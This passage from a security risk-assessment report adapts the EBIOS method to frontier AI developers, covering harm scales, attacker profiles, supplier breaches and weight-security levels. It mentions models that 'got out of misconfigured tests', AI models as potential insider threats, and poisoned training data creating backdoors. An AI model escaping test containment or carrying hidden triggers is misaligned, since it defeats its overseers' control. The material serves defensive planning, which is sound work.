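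The optional fifth level, for catastrophes beyond the organisation, only partly solves the problem. If criminals use a stolen model in an attack that kills 50 people, and the developer loses almost no business, neither level 1 nor level 3 fits. Level 1 excludes any effect on safety, and level 3 requires the organisation itself to be in serious difficulty. ANSSI also advises the team to use the company's existing scale if it has one, and otherwise to write one with the business teams. This is sensible for a factory, but at an AI developer nobody represents the people whom a stolen model might harm when the scale is chosen or written.

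*Recital 110* of the EU's AI Act gives examples of such harm, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, and effects on democratic processes. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends rating harms on graded scales, with bands such as 0 to 10 deaths and 11 to 100, given only as examples. The scale below follows this approach, with two separate ratings.

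| Level | Harm to the company | Harm to society: deaths or damage | Harm to society: other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operations continue normally | No deaths; less than $1 million | A few people, who recover fully |
| 2 | Performance suffers | 1 to 10 deaths; $1 million to $100 million | Thousands of people lose money, privacy or fair treatment |
| 3 | The company survives with serious difficulty | 11 to 100 deaths; $100 million to $1 billion | Millions of people lose money, privacy or fair treatment, or one region loses a vital service |
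| 4 | The company probably doesn't survive | 101 to 1,000 deaths; $1 billion to $10 billion | Severe disruption of a sector or country for weeks |
| 5 | Not used | More than 1,000 deaths; more than $10 billion | Lasting damage to a sector, or a state unable to perform a vital function |

The team rates harm to society at the highest level that any of the effects reaches. It could raise the rating by one level if the harm is irreversible or would spread faster than anyone could respond, since the European Commission's Code lists both features among those that contribute to a systemic risk.

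The last column is included because deaths and dollars alone would distort the ratings. Raman and colleagues point out that people may accept different levels of risk when harm is measured by quality of life rather than lives lost. Infrastructure damage that a rich country can afford may be a catastrophe in a poor one, even if it costs less there.

These are illustrative ratings for the seven feared events, assuming a model that could give substantial help with biological weapons or new kinds of cyberattack:

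| Feared event | Company | Society |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider holds the weights | 3 | 5 |
| A rival knows the training methods | 3 | 4 |
| A finished model has a hidden behaviour | 4 | 5 |
| The model in service gives forbidden help | 3 | 4 |
| All users lose access for more than a day | 2 | 2 |
| User conversations become public | 3 | 3 |
| Nobody can trace the test results | 2 | 4 |

Know-how gets a lower society rating than the weights because the rival still has to pay for a training run, and the delay gives others time to prepare. Test results share last place with the outage in the company column but rise furthest in the society column, to two levels above the outage, because the company may have relied on them to release a dangerous model. Averaging the two ratings would hide this difference, so the team should keep both columns through to the final grid.

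### When is a risk intolerable?

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. Raman and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold depends on how much computation went into the model, and is a first filter for models that need closer oversight. A capability threshold depends on what the model can do, and a risk threshold depends on how likely and severe the harm is.

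Risk thresholds come closest to what people care about. However, Raman and colleagues explain that estimates for rare catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may produce a very broad range when the company needs a specific cutoff. Because risk is so hard to estimate, Koessler and colleagues recommended in 2024 that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Capability thresholds avoid a direct estimate of likelihood, but setting one still involves a judgement about it. For example, a company that sets its threshold at helping a novice to make a known pathogen has implicitly made an assumption about how often such a novice could obtain the materials.

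An EBIOS study can raise the severity rating of an event when a model crosses a capability threshold. For example, a leak of the weights might be rated 2 for its impact on society if the model is below the threshold and 5 if it is above. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Raman and colleagues would set the threshold where a model becomes substantially more useful to a malicious user than existing sources such as the scientific literature and technical manuals. For cyberattacks, they would set it where the model can help to create novel or highly sophisticated attacks.

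The team should base this rating on the model without its safeguards, because a thief can remove them. Raman and colleagues recommend extra margin for models the developer intends to publish, such as a threshold halfway to human-expert level. The same margin is appropriate for stolen weights, because a thief may post them online.

A severity rating for stolen weights also goes out of date. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that models with downloadable weights trail the most capable closed models by six months to a year. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, an attacker gains little by stealing the old one. But Raman and colleagues warn against using the latest rival models as the only baseline, because the total risk could then grow quickly while each release seemed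 to add little. Their warning applies more to releases than to thefts. A developer can reasonably relax the protection of an old model that has many public equivalents, but it shouldn't use the same argument to justify publishing a new one.

Companies also need a rule for uncertain measurements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has set its threshold at a 15-point improvement in novices' success at a dangerous task. A trial finds an improvement of 8 points, with a confidence interval from 1 to 17. The average is below the threshold but the upper end of the interval is above it, so Raman and colleagues would have the company run a larger trial. They also oppose a threshold so low that any detectable improvement crosses it, because this would discourage companies from measuring carefully.

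Raman and colleagues adopt Koessler and colleagues' principle that thresholds should be stricter when a company has considered fewer scenarios. An EBIOS study covers only a small sample of what could go wrong, so a limit for each risk that would be adequate for a complete list of scenarios is too lax for an EBIOS study.

Nobody has yet agreed on the numbers. Raman and colleagues decline to draw red lines, and their examples of more precise thresholds contain placeholders such as "x%" and "y%". They want regulators to set the limits, and cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should do so. Under the European Commission's Code, by contrast, each developer defines and justifies its own acceptance criteria. The developer knows its model best, but it collects the revenue from a release while outsiders bear most of the worst harms. Management can risk the company's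 survival on behalf of its owners, but it has no comparable authority to accept a society rating of 4 or 5. The study should therefore at least record who outside the company agreed to the limit.

### Who would do it, and why?

After defining the feared events, the team considers risk sources and their objectives. If the team knows too little about an attacker's activity in the sector, ANSSI allows it to rate each pair of risk source and objective on motivation and resources alone, with one to three plus signs for each criterion. A total of three or fewer means the pair has low relevance, four means medium, and five or six means high.

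Two official or semi-official descriptions help to mark the ends of the range of attackers' resources. The SL5 draft describes operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state. The European Commission's Code describes a non-state threat as about ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million and their own attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the target.

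| Risk source | Target objective | Motivation | Resources | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State intelligence service | Obtain the weights | +++ | +++ | High |
| State intelligence service | Sabotage a rival country's model during training | ++ | +++ | High |
| Criminal group | Extort money by threatening to publish user data or stop the service | +++ | ++ | High |
| Extremist group | Get the model's help with an attack on the public | +++ | + | Medium |
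| Competitor | Learn the training methods | ++ | ++ | Medium |
| Manager under pressure to release | Make test results look better than they are | ++ | ++ | Medium |
| Departing researcher | Take the training methods to a new employer | ++ | ++ | Medium |
| Activist group | Embarrass the company or interrupt its service | ++ | + | Low |

These ratings are provisional judgements. Those for the two state pairs draw on Thiergart and colleagues, who argue that states have strong incentives to acquire models capable of automating AI research, or to prevent rivals from having them. Sabotage gets one fewer plus for motivation because the attacker doesn't gain a model. The criminal group gets three because it makes its money from extortion. ANSSI notes that some such groups can afford to buy undisclosed vulnerabilities.

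A developer should add activity from its own incident records and from dated public cases, and write down which case supports which rating. The evidence has to match the objective. For example, Raman and colleagues cite 2024 research on malicious language-model applications for sale in underground marketplaces. This shows criminals use AI against other victims, but isn't evidence that they are attacking developers. A lack of past cases is weak reassurance, because a spy who succeeds may leave no public trace.

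Unlike the others, the extremist group doesn't need to break in. It can open an account like any customer and try to get help the model is meant to refuse, so the developer has to protect the model's intended behaviour. The victims would be people outside the company. A team that considers only intruders would miss this group.

Competitors can also have legitimate access. ANSSI describes a company that is a partner in the context of the study but a competitor elsewhere, and recommends ignoring the rivalry when scoring the company as a stakeholder. This is common in AI, where Amazon and Microsoft develop models and also rent computing power to other companies. The team should therefore list such a company twice, as a risk source in workshop 2 and as a stakeholder in workshop 3.

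An insider who acts on her own account is a risk source. If a state bribes an engineer, the state is the risk source and the engineer is a step in its attack path. ANSSI summarises the usual reasons for betraying an employer as money, ideology, compromise and ego.

Senior managers are the most awkward threat to list, because the European Commission's Code counts them among insider threats, yet in EBIOS top management helps choose the risk sources and later accepts the residual risks. A junior analyst may hesitate to name her own head of product. One of the Code's organisational measures helps by requiring that the executive who monitors systemic risk not also be responsible for activities that may create it, such as research and product development. The analyst can then report to someone with less to gain from an early release.

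The team can stay within the suggested maximum of six pairs by treating the departing researcher as a route the competitor could use and putting the activists on a watch list. The six remaining pairs cover all seven feared events, because the criminal group threatens both user data and the service.

### What a score for resources leaves out

A single score for resources can hide an attacker's most important strength. In his master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang instead proposes six attributes, each divided into tiers, to describe people who might misuse a model to build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The table applies these attributes to the two descriptions above, and the choice of tiers is an interpretation.

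| Attribute | Lowest and highest tier | Non-state group in the EU Code | Institution in the SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | 1: prompts through existing interfaces; 5: redefines what is possible | Not stated | Not stated |
| Prior knowledge of the field of harm | 1: none; 5: intuitive mastery | 4 | 5 |
| Organisational capacity | 1: one person or a small cluster; 5: an institution of 100 or more | 2 | 5 |
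| Operational infrastructure | 1: publicly available; 4: large, sustained facilities | 3 | 4 |
| Financial capacity | 1: under $1,000; 5: over $10 million | On the border of 3 and 4 | 5 |
| Time horizon | 1: under 24 hours; 5: over 6 months | 4 | 5 |

As the empty cells show, neither description covers the attackers' skill with AI models, although a thief who can retrain stolen weights is more dangerous than one who can only run them. The scheme's financial tiers are also too coarse for comparing states, since an attacker with $10 million and one with $1 billion are almost in the same tier. The scheme measures capacity but not motivation, so a team would use it to refine the resources score and still need the rest of workshop 2.

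For the extremist group, the extra detail could change the result. Zhang gives the example of a small cell with little money or infrastructure but plenty of specialist knowledge and time. A team that looked mainly at the cell's budget would give it one plus for resources and rate its relevance as medium. A second plus for having a trained biologist would raise the relevance to high.

Zhang also examined how 12 developers described attackers in their safety frameworks as of April 2026. The developer Magic was fairly precise, describing a talented undergraduate-level computer scientist with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others wrote "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining the terms, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attackers for either weapons or cyberattacks.

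Vague descriptions of attackers make test results hard to compare. In a March 2026 trial that Zhang describes, novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices who could only search the internet. A developer worried about expert teams can't infer much from this result, because the trial tested novices. One objection to a common scheme for describing attackers is that companies have good reasons to worry about different ones. Zhang replies that companies can still disagree about whom to fear if they all state their assumptions in the same terms.

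### Two meanings of "risk source"

In EBIOS, a risk source has an objective. The term is much broader in ISO 31000, which defines it as an "element which alone or in combination has the potential to give rise to risk". An older ISO definition, reproduced in IADC's *Risk source*, includes a note that the element can be tangible or intangible, so a frayed cable and a culture of ignoring warnings would both count.

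The European Commission's Code uses the broad meaning. Its list of potential sources of systemic risk has 14 model capabilities, 10 propensities (tendencies to behave in certain ways) and 13 "affordances" and other factors, such as the tools a model can use and how closely people oversee it. Only one entry, on the balance between offence and defence, includes human attackers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that developers must look beyond capabilities to the other sources on the list.

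Most of the Code's entries do have a place in an EBIOS study, but rarely under the heading "risk source":

| Risk source in the Code | Where an EBIOS team would put it |
|---|---|
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Severity of a leak of the weights |
| Number of end users | Severity of harm to society |
| Poor infrastructure security | Gap in the security baseline |
| Number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors | Risk sources and target objectives |
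| Tendency to act against human intent | No ready place |

Because of this difference, a developer that submitted its EBIOS attacker list as its answer to the Code would omit nearly everything the Code covers, and a team that used the Code's list in workshop 2 would have to rate the motivation of items that have none, such as a high user count. The last row shows a difference in substance as well as vocabulary, because both the Code and the SL5 draft treat AI models as possible insider threats, whereas all the attacker profiles in EBIOS are human.

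## How is the risk from suppliers rated?

A spy or an extortionist may find it easier to attack one of a developer's suppliers than the developer itself. In EBIOS, the team compares suppliers by threat level, which is the product of dependency and penetration divided by the product of maturity and trust. These criteria work well for a firm that worries mainly about who can log in to its network. They suit an AI developer less well, because some of its suppliers never log in but still hold its secrets or shape what its models learn.

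The table below divides the suppliers into six groups. Its last column draws partly on the Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), guidance from an open project of the standards body OASIS.

| Supplier group | What it can reach | What the developer loses if it fails | Evidence of its security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Processor design and built-in software, but usually not the network | New computing capacity, then spare parts | Signed software and checks when a machine starts, but little view of the factory |
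| Data centres and cloud providers | The machines used for training and serving, often with copies of the weights | Training and service, and at worst the weights | Outside audits, access logs, cryptographic proof of how machines are set up |
| Software libraries | Anything that the program using them can reach, including passwords | Credentials, integrity of training | Public code, maintainers' record of fixing flaws, signatures |
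| Data contractors | The examples a model learns from, and hints of what the developer is working on | Integrity of training, know-how | Mostly the contractor's own assurances, and samples of its work |
| Business software | Customer and staff records that the developer sends it | User data | Certificates and audit reports |
| Outside evaluators | Unreleased models, test questions, results | A sound basis for release decisions | Mostly the evaluator's own disclosures |

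The next table shows an illustrative score for one typical supplier from each group, using the vaccine firm's thresholds of 2.5 for the danger zone and 0.9 for the control zone.

| Supplier | Dependency | Penetration | Maturity | Trust | Threat level | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source library | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Danger |
| Cloud provider | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1.3 | Control |
| Data contractor | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.75 | Watch |
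| Outside evaluator | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.7 | Watch |
| Chip manufacturer | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.4 | Watch |
| Web analytics provider | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.2 | Watch |

Another team could reasonably set several of these scores a point higher or lower. The low penetration scores are harder to dispute because they follow from ANSSI's definition, which is about access to workstations, servers and buildings. In 2025 and 2026, attackers broke into an analytics provider and a data contractor that worked for leading AI developers, and stole a key from an outside evaluator. All three types of supplier are in the watch zone.

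### Chips, clouds and dependency

Anthropic's share prospectus, which became public on 26 October 2026, shows how much a developer can depend on a few companies. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company identifies its dependence on chips made in Taiwan, particularly by TSMC, as a significant vulnerability. It also relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure.

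Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, another AI company, under terms that run into 2029. The Amazon minimum averages about $0.9 billion a month. The payments to SpaceXAI should reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

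The names and amounts in a prospectus are good evidence for the dependency score, and outsiders rarely see such evidence about a private company. But a prospectus is not a security assessment, and companies that plan to sell shares commonly disclose a wide range of risks, as a finance professor points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

On this evidence, TSMC should score 4 for dependency. Its threat level is only 0.4, however, because the formula multiplies dependency by penetration, and a chip factory has no access to the developer's network. A supplier with a penetration score of 1 can enter the danger zone only if it gets the worst possible score for both maturity and trust. The low rating is reasonable for theft, since TSMC would be a poor route to the weights, but it is misleading for a stoppage, which doesn't depend on network access.

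A team can rate stoppages separately, using only dependency and an estimate of how long the developer could carry on without the supplier. If TSMC closed, machines already in the data centre would keep running, so the developer would first have to delay new training, and users might notice nothing for months. Losing a cloud provider could interrupt the service within minutes.

Scoring suppliers one at a time also hides the dependencies they share. Suppose a developer moves from one cloud provider to three, and could replace any one of them within a few months. Each provider's dependency score might fall from 4 to 3. But if all three are waiting for chips from the same factory, a fire there would delay them all, and the lower scores would understate the risk. The team should therefore add a row for the chip manufacturer, even if the developer has no contract with it.

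Trust is difficult to score for cloud providers. Anthropic warns investors that the major ones compete with it and could favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to computing capacity. ANSSI advises ignoring such rivalry when scoring a partner, which would leave this risk out. Lowering trust from 3 to 2 raises the cloud provider's threat level from 1.3 to 2, but the provider stays in the control zone. Whether the developer can switch providers matters more here than the score, because a developer that has promised a provider billions of dollars cannot easily leave if it is unhappy with the provider's behaviour.

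### Influence without network access

Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion, recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). On 30 March 2026 the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of Mercor's data, and Mercor confirmed a breach within days.

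It is still unclear what the thieves took. The samples that Lapsus$ published included what appeared to be internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* adds that the stolen data appears to include identity documents and recordings of faces and voices. Reports that the thieves also obtained customers' datasets and details of the customers' secret projects remain unconfirmed. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) states as fact that training methods were exposed, but Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* concedes that outsiders don't know how much of that kind of material leaked.

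According to Kannegieter, the reported asking price for non-exclusive use of the data was $1 million, while Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. A rival could therefore have bought the results of many projects for less than Mercor pays its contractors in one day.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations. Their concern is hard to reconcile with a threat level of 0.75. Mercor may have had no access to its customers' networks, but a thief who wanted to know which skills those customers were trying to teach their models had good reason to target Mercor.

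A data contractor can also damage a model. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that people who clean or label data may introduce errors by accident or on purpose, and that poisoned examples can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input triggers it. The reports on Mercor describe theft and do not mention tampering. The security firm Halborn (2026) argues that theft could lead to tampering, because attackers who know how a developer collects its data could poison it more effectively.

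The simplest remedy is to redefine penetration as the greatest influence that a supplier has over any business value, whether through the network, information it holds or data it provides. The data contractor would then get a 3 instead of a 1, and its threat level would rise from 0.75 to 2.25, near the top of the control zone. The team would have to write scenarios about the contractor.

The new definition should not raise every score, and Mixpanel is a useful test of this. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics provider, to see how people used the website for its API. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025) reports that in November 2025 an attacker used a phishing text message to get into part of Mixpanel's systems and exported a dataset. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists names, email addresses, approximate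 locations, browser details and account identifiers among the information that may have leaked. The attacker got no conversations, passwords or payment details.

OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, began wider security reviews of its other vendors and raised its requirements for all of them, though it did not say what the new requirements were. In December it clarified that the breach had affected some ChatGPT users as well as API customers. Under the new definition, Mixpanel might get a 2 for penetration because it held some user data. That would double its threat level to 0.3 but keep it in the watch zone. This seems right for a supplier that OpenAI could drop at once and that held no secrets about its models, although the leaked addresses could help someone send convincing phishing emails to OpenAI's customers.

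The risk from outside evaluators is harder to rate. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, disclosed two security incidents. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. It called both near misses and increased its spending on security.

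A key for an unreleased model would have been a much more serious loss. If the team raises the evaluator's penetration from 2 to 3 for this reason, its threat level goes from 0.7 to 1, just inside the control zone. Evaluators can also be a shared dependency, like chip factories. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that incidents at these three developers had one testing company in common. Some of the incidents involved models that got out of misconfigured tests.

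### The suppliers' own suppliers

The Mercor breach began with third-party software, an open-source library called LiteLLM that connects applications to AI services. Programmers typically download it millions of times a day. A hacking group called TeamPCP planted code in it to collect passwords and other credentials. The code was found and removed within hours, but Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. Nolan notes that it is unclear how Lapsus$ then got Mercor's data, although security researchers believe Lapsus$ and TeamPCP had recently started working together.

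A developer that had scored all its direct suppliers would have had a row for Mercor. It would have had a row for LiteLLM only if its own programmers used the library, and that row would have described the risk to the developer's machines, not to Mercor's. None of the four criteria directly measures a supplier's dependence on its own suppliers.

It fits best in the maturity score. A contractor that cannot list the software it uses, or say how quickly it would learn of a tampered library, does not deserve a 2. Lowering the data contractor's maturity score to 1 raises its threat level from 2.25 to 4.5, well into the danger zone. The same company has now received threat levels of 0.75, 2.25 and 4.5, depending on how the team reads two of the criteria. A team should therefore write down its reading beside the score so that later readers know what the number means.

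Hardware has the same problem. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, 2026) reports that malware hit TSMC in 2018 through an outside IT provider. An AI developer would have had no dealings with that provider and probably no reason to know its name.

This white paper, by a British innovation company and a research centre at Oxford University, also tried to measure how far organisations can see into their AI supply chains. Before a workshop in September 2025, the researchers surveyed 18 people from 13 organisations, including Microsoft, Lloyds Banking Group and BAE Systems. Fourteen people (78%) said their organisation had limited or partial visibility, and five (28%) said theirs had changed vendors because of problems with trust or compliance. The organisations had agreed to join a project on AI supply chain security, so they may have been more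 aware of the problem than most.

The survey is too small to support an estimate for the whole economy, and most respondents work for organisations that buy AI and do not train frontier models. The paper's list of 11 "grey zones", where it is unclear who is responsible for what, is more useful to a developer. One is outsourced annotation, which can obscure where training data came from and how good it is. Another is employees' unofficial use of AI tools, which can leave the security team unable to rate a supplier because it doesn't know the supplier is being used.

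### What a developer can ask for

The Coalition for Secure AI proposes controls for most of the supplier groups. It recommends locking each software library to a specific version and checking the file's hash, a kind of checksum, before use. It suggests judging maintainers by how active they are and how quickly they respond to reports of flaws. It also recommends banning file formats such as Python's pickle, because a model saved in that format can run hidden code when someone loads it.

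For data, the coalition wants a manifest that records every source, its version, its checksum and each change made during cleaning. The developer should also protect the record of its "mixture weights", which determine how heavily training draws on each source. In the coalition's example, 80% of the data comes from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. An attacker who raised the forum share to 30% would give forum posts six times as much influence, and a check of the documents alone would miss the change because none of them had been altered.

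During a long training run, the software regularly saves the unfinished model as a checkpoint. An insider could alter a recent checkpoint and then force the run to restart from it. The coalition therefore recommends that developers sign every checkpoint and verify the signature before training continues. It also proposes tamper-proof evaluation records, because someone could otherwise use fraudulent results to get a malicious model approved.

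Customers of a cloud provider should ask for cryptographic proof that the machines match their declared configuration, along with access logs, scans for vulnerable software and assessments by outside auditors. A small customer may well not get these, but a developer that spends billions of dollars a year has more influence, provided it makes its demands before it signs the contract.

The guidance pairs each threat with a mitigation and an impact but does not rate likelihood or cost, so a developer with a limited budget could not use it to decide what to do first. EBIOS ranks suppliers but does not specify what to require of a company that labels data. A team can use EBIOS's threat levels to decide which suppliers to address first and the coalition's tables to choose the measures.

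The US standards agency NIST also publishes general guidance on cybersecurity risk in supply chains, SP 800-161. A developer would have to add measures for training data and model files. Plexal and the Oxford centre recommend adapting existing frameworks from bodies such as ISO and NIST to AI in this way.

### Contracts, audits and component lists

A contract can limit what a supplier receives, set a deadline for reporting a breach and give the developer the right to leave. By OpenAI's account, Mixpanel learned of the intrusion on 9 November 2025 and shared the affected dataset with OpenAI on 25 November, 16 days later. A contractual deadline could have shortened that delay, but it could not have recovered the data. The volunteers who maintain an open-source library usually have no contract with the companies that use it, so the developer cannot demand anything of them.

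An audit provides evidence about the controls the auditor examined, as they were at the time. It can show that a data contractor encrypts its files and removes former employees' accounts. It provides much less evidence about whether an employee will respond to a convincing text message, which is how the attacker got into Mixpanel. Audits also go out of date, and the Coalition for Secure AI warns that cloud providers may reconfigure their machines without telling customers.

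Component lists are most useful after somebody has discovered a problem. When news of the LiteLLM attack broke, a company with an up-to-date list could quickly find which of its systems used the library and replace the passwords stored there. Before then, the list would have contained only an ordinary entry for a popular library. Checking the file's hash would not have exposed the attack either if the tampered file was the one on the official download site, because a matching hash shows only that two files are the same. A company that had set its systems to use an older version of LiteLLM would have been safer, since they would not have downloaded the new one automatically. The malicious code was available only for hours, so a list updated monthly could have missed it.

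A list of training data can show which contractor supplied a file and when, which helps the developer remove the file later. But to find out whether an expert gave a wrong answer on purpose, the developer has to examine the work itself. For example, it can give some of the same questions to two contractors that don't know about each other and look into the answers that differ.

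## How is the risk from holders of the model weights assessed?

Some of the listed suppliers, such as cloud providers and outside evaluators, can also be weight custodians, meaning that they hold a copy of the weights. Anyone who steals one copy gets the whole model, so the team lists every copy and then works out which attackers each custodian could keep out.

### Who holds a copy?

The entries below describe typical arrangements, and contracts vary.

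| Custodian | Who controls the machines | Who can read the weights | Who would notice a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, in its own clusters | The developer | Staff with access to the systems that store or run the model | The developer, if it monitors copying |
| Cloud provider that trains or serves the model | The provider runs the hardware, and the developer runs its software on it | The developer's staff, possibly the provider's administrators | Either party, though each has only part of the logs |
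| Customer with a private installation | The customer | The customer's administrators, unless the hardware prevents it | The customer, which may or may not tell the developer |
| Evaluator with deep access | The developer or the evaluator, depending on where the tests run | The evaluator's researchers, if they get more than a query interface | Whoever runs the machines |
| Government body with deep access | The government or the developer | Officials and contractors | Whoever runs the machines, but a government might keep the theft secret |
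| Anyone who downloads an open-weight model | Each downloader | Everyone | Nobody, because there is nothing left to steal |

Stealing weights leaves the originals in place, so a custodian that doesn't monitor copying will probably miss the theft. RAND, a US research organisation, notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that most advanced intrusions, such as those by states, go undiscovered for years. A customer that has never reported a theft may just have poor monitoring.

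The cloud provider is the hardest custodian to assess, because its staff control the hardware underneath the developer's software. Confidential computing could stop them from reading the weights, because the processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the machine's operator cannot read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw it as the next step for protecting weights, although it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. In a March 2026 draft, Thiergart and colleagues still describe gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's main processor for part of the protection, and commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. A cloud provider's technicians have physical access to the machines, so a developer shouldn't assume that the chip alone protects the weights from them.

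Every custodian of the weights except the developer is a stakeholder in EBIOS terms. Under the previous section's broader definition of penetration, a custodian that can read the full weights scores 4, even if it can't log in to the developer's network. This raises the outside evaluator's threat level from 0.7 to 1.3, the same as the cloud provider's.

### Defining a level by its attacker

The threat level ranks custodians but doesn't show whether any of them could stop a particular attacker. RAND's scheme addresses this by sorting attacks into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. RAND researchers defined the categories after interviewing 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. Each category includes all the abilities of the ones below it. The categories describe operations, so a state's routine operation can be OC4 while one of its top priorities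 is OC5.

Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs against the corresponding category:

| Level | Attack it should withstand | Typical attackers | Some measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Hobbyists, hackers who attack targets at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts (OC2) | Professional hackers, capable groups with other priorities | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of copies |
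| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Restricted interfaces to the weights, two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Intelligence agencies, state-sponsored groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) | The few operations that leading states prioritise | A completely isolated network for storage, eight layers |

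To decide which measures belong at which level, RAND compiled 38 attack vectors in nine groups. They include running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, tampering with suppliers, breaking into buildings and bribing staff. With the experts' help, RAND scored each vector's feasibility from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for each category of attacker. A measure against a vector normally belongs at the lowest level where the vector scores above 1 for the corresponding attacker. If a vector scored 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5, defences against it would start at SL4. Eight of the 38 vectors are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that has planned only for criminals may have no defence against them.

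The scores describe a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 security. They already account for both whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead and whether the attack would work, so a team that uses them in workshop 4 should not adjust the likelihood again for motivation. But it should allow for repeated attempts, because several states may each try more than once.

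A level is a claim about which attackers a company can withstand, and the list of measures is only evidence for that claim. RAND describes its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a company that has implemented every SL3 measure may still be vulnerable to a criminal group. The scheme covers only the theft of weights, not tampering with training or service outages.

RAND warns that strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another, and it lists less secure copies of sensitive data as an attack vector. The weights are therefore only as safe as their least secure copy. Suppose a developer protects its own clusters to SL4, its cloud provider reaches SL3, and a customer with a private installation reaches SL2. A criminal group that can't steal the weights from the developer or the cloud provider can still steal them from the customer,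 so the model as a whole has SL2 protection. Spending more on the developer's clusters won't raise that level. The developer could help the customer reach SL3, remove the installation and serve the customer remotely, or replace the installed model with a less capable one.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to people numbering in the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's definitions reflect the uncertainty at the top of the scale. Systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, but an SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

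The feasibility scores may also be out of date, since they describe what attackers could do in 2024. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a US national programme, Nevo expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers increasingly capable. If a criminal group can use a model to carry out attacks that once required an intelligence agency, some SL4 measures will become necessary at SL3.

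### The draft standard for SL5

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force, whose draft standard Thiergart and colleagues wrote, wants developers to be able by 2028 or 2029 to implement SL5 within six months of deciding to. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, participants include decision-makers from AI laboratories, data centre operators and chip providers.

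The draft covers only requirements that take years to prepare for, such as those for buildings, hardware and staff vetting. It supplements SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and assumes that a developer will also apply most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

The design centres on a network with no connection to the outside world, which the developer uses to build, train and run models internally. The systems that work directly with the most sensitive weights are kept in "weight enclaves" within this network, each in a single building. These systems run only tested and cryptographically signed code. Two authorised people must be present in the protected areas, and anyone without the highest clearance must be escorted at all times.

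The draft also requires a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, so that a thief who defeats every other defence still can't get the weights out quickly. It doesn't set the limit. As a hypothetical example, if the weights take up 2 terabytes and the enclave can send out 1 megabit per second, copying them out would take about 185 days. The same connection could supply text to 500 people at 250 characters per second each.

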